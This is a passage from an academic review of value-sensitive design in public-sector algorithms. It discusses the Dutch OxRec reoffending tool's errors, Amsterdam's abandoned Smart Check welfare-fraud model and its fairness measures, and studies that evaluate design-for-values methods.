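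This is honest, but it lets people avoid a difficult argument too easily. Petersen concedes that it is hard to tell an irresolvable conflict from one that people have not thought about for long enough. He also does not consider van de Poel's minimum thresholds, which can exclude some options before deliberation begins. For example, citizens who cannot agree on how to weigh accuracy against transparency may still agree that nobody should go to prison because of a score that no one is allowed to examine.

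### What developers and users want

*Wertbasiertes Design von Entscheidungsunterstützungssystemen* (Lüthi, Matt and Myrach, 2022) builds on the kind of empirical work that Hayes and colleagues left for later. Lüthi, Matt and Myrach had interviewed 16 developers and users of two systems that authorities use to judge how dangerous potentially violent people are. The users came from the police, social work and medicine. The interviews took a year and a half because the users were so few and so hard to reach.

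Developers and users were in tension over five values:

- *traceability*, or understanding how the tool reaches a classification
- *reliability*, or getting the same information whenever the inputs are the same
- *neutrality*, or keeping personal prejudice out of the assessment
- *support*, or making the work simpler and faster
- *trust* in the tool

These tensions had not been an issue with the earlier paper instruments, and many came from misunderstandings that unclear classifications made possible. For example, users want a tool they can trust, while developers may deliberately avoid encouraging that trust so that users keep making their own assessments.

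The interviews led to four guidelines. Developers should keep information constantly available and accessible, make the tool transparent, anticipate that people will use it in isolation, and meet the needs of both novices and experts.

In their 2022 article, Lüthi and colleagues add a procedure for turning such values into system requirements. Developers ask whether each value affects the algorithm, the user interface or the accompanying material, such as manuals and training. They then estimate how much has to change and, for large changes, work out what they still need to ask. The support people want from the tool turned out to depend on when they consult it. Some want a first indication at the start of a case, others a check on their gut feeling halfway through, and others confirmation at the end, so a single screen is unlikely to suit them all.

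The main weakness is that nobody interviewed the people the tools assess, who are indirect stakeholders and have the most to lose. Their absence shows in the list of values, where even privacy appears as something users can grant to the person being assessed.

Lüthi and colleagues also assume that reliability, neutrality and freedom from bias are already basic properties of the two systems, which would be of little use without them. They therefore expect these values to need only small or moderate changes. The history of OxRec suggests that developers should test such assumptions.

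### What went wrong with OxRec

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid examined the software in 2025 and found three errors dating from 2018. The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so the tool overestimated the risk for people who had not been in prison and underestimated it for those who had. They had also classed people detained for less than six months as non-prisoners, and had entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571.

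The inspectorate estimated the combined effect of these errors and some flaws in the method. For general reoffending, about 21 per cent of the results fell into the wrong category, with 14 per cent too low and 7 per cent too high. For violent reoffending, the figure was about 6 per cent. These numbers come from a computer simulation of the possible combinations of answers rather than a count of real cases, so the share of actual suspects with a wrong label may have been higher or lower.

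OxRec had other problems that correct code would not have solved. Its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch used it for suspects and people on probation as well as prisoners. They also defined eleven of the thirteen characteristics differently. In Sweden, for example, only paid work counted as having a job, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. This is emergent bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, because the Dutch used the tool on a population it was not designed for.

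A validation study had given some warning, since OxRec distinguished reoffenders from other people less well in the Netherlands than in Sweden. The probability that it gave a higher score to a randomly chosen reoffender than to a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend was 0.68 in the Netherlands and 0.75 in Sweden. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The developers found that OxRec overestimated the risk for Dutch people, so they lowered everyone's score in the same way, but they did not recalculate the individual weights.

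The attempt to make OxRec fairer also had a technical flaw. The original tool included migration background, which the probation service did not want to use. The service gave everybody 30.75 per cent of the weight for having a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners, but it did not recalculate the other weights without this factor. The tool also still used income and a neighbourhood score, both of which can indicate ethnicity.

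The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that this might lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service concluded that OxRec did not discriminate and took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination. The inspectorate considers such variables unlawful without additional safeguards. The state secretary replied in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that the variables might be justifiable and promised further investigation.

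Human oversight was supposed to catch bad scores. Officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, but the software did not show them which answers had raised a score. An internal podcast told them that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. Van den Hoven had warned in 1998 that people who work under pressure with a system they cannot inspect may come to see the world as the system presents it, and that overruling it then feels like taking a moral risk they cannot justify. The philosopher Emma Rooksby later objected that nobody is compelled to believe a computer. That is true, but an officer who has heard the podcast needs some confidence to disagree with the score.

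The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025 and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its report. Officers continued to assess the risk of reoffending, with a colleague's check replacing the tool. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the aim is to bring OxRec back once the service has made all the improvements, and the state secretary expected to update parliament in the autumn of 2026. Nobody can establish how many people received a different sentence because of the errors, since there is no way to reconstruct what each officer would have advised without them.

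Like OxRec, another Dutch tool, Preselect Recidive has attracted criticism. In January 2025 the news site Follow the Money called it an unreliable algorithm that brands young people as future criminals. Parliament asked for an explanation, and the government answered in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025).

### Can the method conclude that a tool should not be built?

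Under van de Poel's combined procedure, if no option meets every moral minimum, designers should ask whether to make the product at all. Petersen rejects a simpler rule, that people should not use a tool if its values conflict, because under that rule we would probably never use AI. His objection does not apply to van de Poel's procedure, which allows conflicts as long as every value gets its minimum.

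The answer then depends on which minimums people accept. Many would say that nobody should spend extra time in prison for a crime they have not committed and may never commit. If this is an obligation, a tool for lengthening sentences fails no matter how accurate it is or how evenly its errors are distributed. Hayes and colleagues come close to this view. They think it would be extreme, and arguably unreasonable, to keep someone in prison longer because of a score alone, but they see little harm in using a score to offer a voluntary visit from a social worker. So the method may rule out one use of a tool and allow another.

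Anyone who refuses to use such a tool also has to consider the alternative. Judges and probation officers estimated how dangerous people were long before software, and the Dutch probation service adopted OxRec partly to counter its officers' unconscious bias. If it is wrong to lengthen a sentence because of a prediction, it is equally wrong when a judge makes the prediction unaided. If the objection is only that the tool makes too many mistakes, someone has to investigate empirically whether people make fewer, and neither the seven values nor the target value can replace that investigation.

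Designers will probably not be the ones to refuse to build a risk-assessment tool, either. A company with a contract to build one will ask how to build it well, and the procedure of Hayes and colleagues begins at that point. Legislators are in a better position to refuse. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely on the basis of profiling. The inspectorate concluded that OxRec looks at first sight like such a system, but escapes the ban because the officer's final assessment does not rest on profiling alone. It would instead be a high-risk system, which has to meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030. The probation service had argued that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the case in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

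If the inspectorate is right, OxRec is legal only because officers exercise their own judgement. When an officer just copies the score, the reason for allowing the tool no longer holds, and a reader of the finished advice might not be able to tell that the score was copied.

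## Welfare algorithms and the evidence from practice

Requiring an officer to make the final decision does not establish what the person being scored is entitled to from the officer or the software. In *Designing for human rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) look to human rights for the answer.

### From human rights to design requirements

Aizenberg and van den Hoven thought work on the ethics of AI had split in two. Engineers treated discrimination as a mathematical problem and built solutions without studying the people affected. Others called for transparency and fairness but did not explain how to build a system that had them. The values hierarchy is meant to connect these two kinds of work.

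They put four values from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights at the top: human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. They chose these because, in their view, no other set of values is as widely shared by the member states or has stronger institutions behind it. They accept that human rights are controversial and that other societies might choose differently. They did not use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because an analysis for the whole world would have had to be even more abstract.

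Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat these rights as moral values rather than as law. A designer who follows their approach asks what the value behind the right to data protection requires in a particular system. This may be more than the law demands as courts have interpreted it.

In "Designing for Human Rights in AI", dignity comes first and the other values serve it. Because dignity is hard to define, the paper uses Moshe Halbertal's account of three ways to violate it. The first is to humiliate people by making them helpless or taking away their control over how they present themselves. The second is to treat them as a mere means, and the third is to dismiss what they have to contribute. For example, a biased decision that nobody can explain humiliates the person it concerns, and automation may make a whole community of workers feel superfluous.

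Freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life come directly below dignity. Below them are non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety, which are more familiar in discussions of AI. Privacy, for instance, serves both freedom and equality, since officials cannot favour or disadvantage someone because of personal facts they do not know.

From there down, the designers have to work with stakeholders in the particular setting. The stakeholders might decide that privacy requires informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. The designers could then encrypt the data and require users to opt in explicitly. For each step, the stakeholders explain how the lower item serves the higher one. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, contribute to it, make it possible or remove an obstacle to it. This makes the lines in van de Poel's diagram easier to criticise,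 because each comes with a reason.

Solidarity is especially relevant to welfare. Statistical models assess applicants by comparing their data with other people's, whereas a benefit exists because of what has happened to the applicant, such as illness or job loss. Aizenberg and van den Hoven also object to "data determinism", their term for judging people by what an algorithm predicts they might do rather than by what they have done and intend to do.

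They suggest dividing an activity into its goal and the human practice around it before automating any of it. At a university, software could produce a study plan that fits a student's grades, but a human adviser may also calm an anxious student or discover an unexpected interest. A welfare office could similarly separate finding a mistake in a form from helping the applicant correct it.

### A partial answer to the critics

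The Charter partly answers Manders-Huits, who wanted a way to tell which stakeholder values deserve weight. Designers who start from it have a reason to prevent discrimination even if nobody they interview cares about it. They also make clear where their values come from, as Borning and Muller wanted. The Charter is much like the mid-level theories that Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend, since people can support its principles for different moral reasons.

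Aizenberg and van den Hoven offer little argument for the Charter beyond its wide acceptance, and they acknowledge that their choice has a normative bias. Agreement among governments does not show that the Charter's values are right, any more than a survey would.

The Charter also gives little help with conflicts. On social media, for example, freedom of expression can conflict with protection from hate speech and disinformation. Aizenberg and van den Hoven advise people to recognise such tensions and deliberate about them in context. The Charter is a good list of what designers may not ignore, but they still need a way to choose when two items on it favour different designs.

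Much also depends on who turns the values into norms. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave open who should pick the stakeholders, how to tell whether they agree, and how many rounds of revision are enough. They hold the company or public body that introduces a system responsible for designing it well, and they want the state to oversee the process and settle disputes that the stakeholders cannot.

### When no design is acceptable

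The stakeholders may find that no proposed design meets their most important norms. Aizenberg and van den Hoven see this as an opportunity for innovation, but they warn against assuming that the solution must be some form of AI. If every design still falls short, the hierarchy shows which norms, values and rights the system would violate. The designers should then accept that introducing AI in that context would do harm.

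Aizenberg and van den Hoven compare this to the way cars, aeroplanes and bridges have to meet certification standards. This is firmer than the procedure of Hayes and colleagues, which begins once somebody has decided to build a tool. But the comparison is incomplete, because an inspector can keep an aeroplane on the ground by refusing to certify it, while stakeholders who reject an algorithm can't block its use unless somebody gives them that power.

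### The childcare-benefits scandal

The public learned in 2019 that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

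Nature's *To make AI fair, here's what we must learn to do* gives a lower figure of 25,000 parents and reports that more than 1,000 children went into foster care. The risk factors included low income and dual nationality. Officials demanded years of benefits back without waiting for proof, so the harm came from both the scores and how officials acted on them.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

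Amsterdam began designing a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check in the year the scandal broke. Its officials knew about the earlier failures and wanted to show that a city could check applications fairly.

In the existing process, a caseworker read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. They found nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

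The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for ethnicity such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to trace.

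The model did not decide who received welfare. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official description of Smart Check, one employee first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The training data had two weaknesses. If caseworkers had been prejudiced against a group, the model could learn the prejudice from their records. And more than half the cases in the data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

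### Four ways to measure fairness

The city gave journalists the model's code. Privacy law prevented it from handing over the data, so it ran the journalists' tests itself. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the model's first version on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
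|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the flagged people did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of the people who needed no investigation did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

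The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate but non-Dutch applicants on the other three measures. As with COMPAS, designers generally cannot equalise all four measures between the two groups at once.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, reasoning that needless investigations harm people and that groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

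This is a reasonable specification of fairness, but it can still leave some people worse off. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7 per cent, the same as the Dutch one, the model would still have flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch ones. This gap would remain because wrongly flagged applicants would make up the same share of each group, while a smaller share of the non-Dutch group needed no investigation.

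### The people on welfare object

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project when the city consulted them, but the Participation Council did not. The council is a 15-person committee, including welfare recipients and their advocates, that advises the city on recipients' behalf.

Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. In response to its comments, they reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age. But the council stopped cooperating after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. The council considered the model disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

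Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefit system and feared another scandal. Those feelings may explain the members' distrust, but they do not answer the argument about proportionality. Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare in Amsterdam, worried that officials would use the software to avoid responsibility, making mistakes harder for applicants to correct.

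### From a promising test to a failed pilot

The city went ahead and ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications. It had experts re-examine the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to flag someone wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality. It was also 14 per cent more likely to flag men wrongly than women.

The developers then *reweighted* the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and they did the opposite among cases that had not. This weakened the statistical connection between non-Western nationality and errors in applications.

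In tests, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents. The developers had tried to correct only the bias by nationality.

The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. It could therefore compare the model with the people it was meant to replace.

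| Who or what screened the applications | Who was more likely to get a wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men and people with a foreign nationality, especially a non-Western one |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Little difference by nationality, but other gaps remained |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women, Dutch nationals and applicants with children |

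*L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that the pilot took place in 2023 with 1,600 real applications. In earlier tests the model had seemed 20 per cent better than people at finding applications that needed checking, but in the pilot it was no better than a caseworker, and the number of investigations rose instead of falling. The model was also 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

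Lighthouse Reports has a likely explanation for some of this. The training data contained far more problem cases than the real applications did, so the score at which the model flagged someone was probably too low. The city could have raised this threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the reversal of the bias, which is harder to explain. The city also could not compare the model's biases with the caseworkers' during the pilot, because the model had replaced the old screening.

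Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because he could not justify continuing with such a biased algorithm. The city abandoned the project in the autumn of 2024, after spending hundreds of thousands of euros, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

Applicants went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than humans. The question is fair here because the city stopped the model over its measured errors but made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' errors, which it had also measured.

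Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights campaigner who advised the city informally, would have objected even to an unbiased model. He questions whether a government may use data about people's past to judge how they will behave. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. A city that followed her advice might spend the money on clearer forms, which would also help people who make honest mistakes.

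### Amsterdam did not test the Delft method

There is no evidence that Amsterdam used value-sensitive design or design for values. The Algorithm Register lists other methods that the city used, including data protection and human rights impact assessments, an AI impact assessment, an ethical guide and a framework from the national Court of Auditors. Lighthouse Reports describes the project as an attempt at "Responsible AI", a broad collection of technical and ethical guidelines. The failure of Smart Check is therefore not evidence that the Delft method fails.

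The case is still awkward for supporters of design for values, because the city did much of what they recommend. It consulted the people affected, defined fairness, tested the model in stages and stopped when the results were bad. Supporters need to explain what their method would have added.

Value-sensitive design might have made the city take the Participation Council's objection more seriously. The council opposed any profiling of applicants, and the city responded by removing some variables. If officials had drawn a values hierarchy from the Charter down, they would have seen that the objection concerned the rights at the top, which no change to the variables could settle. They might also have treated the council's opposition as a value dam and looked for a different way to reduce needless investigations.

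But the method would not have settled whose judgement counts. The council rejected the project, while the city's privacy advisers and Deloitte approved it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven say that stakeholders may conclude that no design is acceptable, but they do not say what should happen when only some stakeholders reach that conclusion. IJmker, a city councillor, later complained that the project had produced a lot of careful paperwork while the city dismissed questions such as its position on profiling as "philosophical". A design team could likewise fill in a values hierarchy carefully and still dismiss such questions.

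### Few projects use the whole method

Most published value-sensitive design projects used only part of the method. Till Winkler and Sarah Spiekermann (2018) reviewed 113 papers on projects from 1996 to 2016. Only 17 of the papers (15 per cent) described projects that had carried out all three of Friedman's investigations: conceptual, empirical and technical.

A paper may describe only one stage of a longer project, so the real share could be higher. Completing all three investigations also does not guarantee a good product. But Friedman and her colleagues expect designers to learn by going back and forth between them, and the other 96 papers cannot show whether that works.

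### A course for government IT staff

Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel (2025), in *Digital ethics by design*, provide more direct evidence about the Delft version. They taught design for values at a Dutch government organisation that develops IT for other public bodies, then studied what the participants did with it. They ran the course twice between March 2022 and March 2024, each time as six four-hour sessions over three months.

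The participants practised on two hypothetical AI systems. One decided when to charge electric cars, taking account of the grid, solar power and drivers' preferences. The other told citizens about benefits they might be entitled to. Participants identified stakeholders, wrote scenarios, drew values hierarchies and tried van de Poel's strategies for value conflicts.

Sattlegger and colleagues list 12 participants, among them project managers, IT architects, advisers and a director. They observed the exercises, held discussions after every session and surveyed participants at the end. They met one group again after a year and the other after several months. At these meetings, participants responded to 13 statements by raising a green card, a red card or both. Nine people responded to each statement.

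| Statement | Agree | Both | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know more about the ethical side of data applications | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| I can raise ethical issues within my organisation | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| I can raise ethical issues with the client | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| I use parts of the course when taking on or carrying out assignments | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| The course gave me practical tools for my daily tasks | 2 | 3 | 4 |
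| I now ask critical questions about values more often | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| I now discuss ethical values more often with my team or client | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| I need more practical experience to apply the methods | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The clearest benefit was a shared vocabulary. Participants found it easier to name a value conflict and discuss it with colleagues or clients, though one said this worked much better with people who had taken the course. Some later put the methods into contract documents, worked on a statement of the organisation's values or set up a working group on AI. Several of those who asked no more critical questions than before said they had already been asking them.

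The participants remembered the values hierarchy as one of the most useful parts of the course, but they rarely used it to derive technical requirements. They mostly used the approach early in a project, to discuss with a client what was needed. One participant had worked on a real app that told citizens about subsidies. The team had considered privacy, transparency and fairness, but had assumed that people failed to claim subsidies because they did not know about them. The participant now thought that some people might not claim them because they distrusted the government, in which case the app would not solve the problem.

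### What the organisation allowed

Clients and the government hierarchy often limited what participants could do. How much they could discuss values depended on the client's goodwill, and an existing legal framework tended to crowd out the discussion. One participant said that value conflicts in government quickly end in satisficing, and that "good enough" often means whatever has been achieved when the money and time run out. Van de Poel bases his thresholds on moral obligations partly to prevent them from being set this way.

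Participants also wanted their organisation to state its values. Two found it hard to tell when they had translated a value into a norm well enough, which Richardson's adequacy test is supposed to determine. Others said that the project owners, managers and clients who make the decisions should have taken the course.

Sattlegger and colleagues conclude that support from the organisation and its leaders is crucial. Their survey seems to contradict this, since none of the nine participants simply agreed that they needed more support from their organisation, supervisors or colleagues, and seven disagreed. This is probably because participants felt well supported within their own organisation, and most of the obstacles came from its clients and from politics.

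Sattlegger and colleagues also criticise the approach itself. It comes from engineering, and participants liked its systematic way of discussing design. But it gave them little help with questions of power, such as who should be involved in a decision, or with changing the wider system.

These results are encouraging but weak as evidence. Sattlegger and colleagues designed, taught and evaluated the course, and van de Poel developed much of what they taught. The participants volunteered, though supervisors encouraged some of them, and many already cared about ethics. They gave their answers in front of their teachers. The study had no comparison group, and nobody examined whether the systems participants built afterwards were any better. Sattlegger and colleagues acknowledge their involvement and the self-selection, and call for comparative and long-term studies.

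### Thirty-six norms for fair decisions

Lazo (2020), in *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness*, a master's thesis at Delft, tried to give software developers more detailed help. Claudio Lazo argued that automated decision systems become biased partly because their developers never specify what fair behaviour would be. He took a conception of fairness from research on how people judge fairness in organisations, and divided it into four dimensions:

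- *distributive* fairness, which concerns who gets what
- *procedural* fairness, which concerns how the decision is made
- *informational* fairness, which concerns the explanations people receive
- *interpersonal* fairness, which concerns whether they are treated with respect

Lazo specified these dimensions further into 36 norms and linked them to existing measures and techniques. Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share, was narrow by comparison because it concerned only how a burden was distributed. A model could satisfy it and still leave applicants without an explanation or a way to challenge the result, as Kroon feared.

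To test the approach, Lazo built a prototype tool and gave it to 12 people, who used it to design a hypothetical system for loan decisions and then to audit one. They specified an average of 3.75 requirements. They found the tool useful for both tasks, especially for thinking about what fairness involves, but rated it less useful as they worked through the tasks.

The experiment suggests that a detailed list can help people think about fairness. It does not show that they would build a fairer system, since nobody built the loan system or applied for a loan. A long list may also lead developers to choose the norms that are easiest to program. The 36 norms would be more useful if the people affected helped choose which matter most.

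### How could anyone tell whether it works?

Van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there seem to be few good examples of projects that addressed several values throughout the design process and then systematically evaluated the result. Researchers have concentrated on the early phases, such as finding and specifying values, and have paid less attention to technical choices, use and maintenance. Smart Check shows why the later phases matter. Its reweighted model looked fair by nationality in tests but was biased in the opposite direction a few months later.

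Amsterdam also illustrates a problem that van de Poel concedes, the lack of a good validation method. The city could count the wrongful flags in each group, but those counts could not show whether an equal false positive share was the right requirement. Van de Poel therefore prefers the term "design for privacy" to "privacy-by-design", which suggests that designers can solve every privacy problem in advance.

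The researchers who met in Leiden in 2016 made evaluation one of their eight grand challenges. Friedman and colleagues explain that the early projects only had to show that designers could take account of values at all, whereas the questions now are how to do it well and what difference it makes. They suggest four ways to evaluate value-sensitive design as a whole, each of which would leave some doubt.

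| Proposed evidence | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|
| The method produces designs that support moral values in many fields | Someone still has to show that the designs support those values |
| Stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of ordinary design | People may accept a design that wrongs somebody else |
| The method succeeds in projects where ordinary design had failed | The second team can learn from the first team's mistakes |
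| Particular audiences become convinced that the method works | They may be convinced by weak evidence |

Friedman and colleagues also propose collecting failed projects as well as successful ones. A project may fail because the method is at fault, or because the designers lacked skill, applied the method badly or framed the problem wrongly. Researchers cannot tell these causes apart when they have only a few successes to study.

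A controlled comparison would provide stronger evidence. *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design* (Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen, 2024) describes a plan for one in the public sector. The researchers want to develop a set of tools, including an instrument to measure how far an AI system embodies public values. One group of developers would use the tools and a control group would not. The researchers would interview participants about their ethical awareness before and after, and a panel of experts in ethics and AI would judge whether the finished systems embodied the values chosen at the start.

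This plan has no results yet, but the control group would address the main weakness of the Delft course, and the panel would examine the systems as well as the people who built them. The plan's weak point is its choice of judges, because Slingerland and colleagues would rely on experts, first to select and rank the public values and then to assess the systems. In Amsterdam, the professional advisers approved of Smart Check but the representatives of the people it would score did not, so a panel made up only of experts could easily miss the most serious objection.
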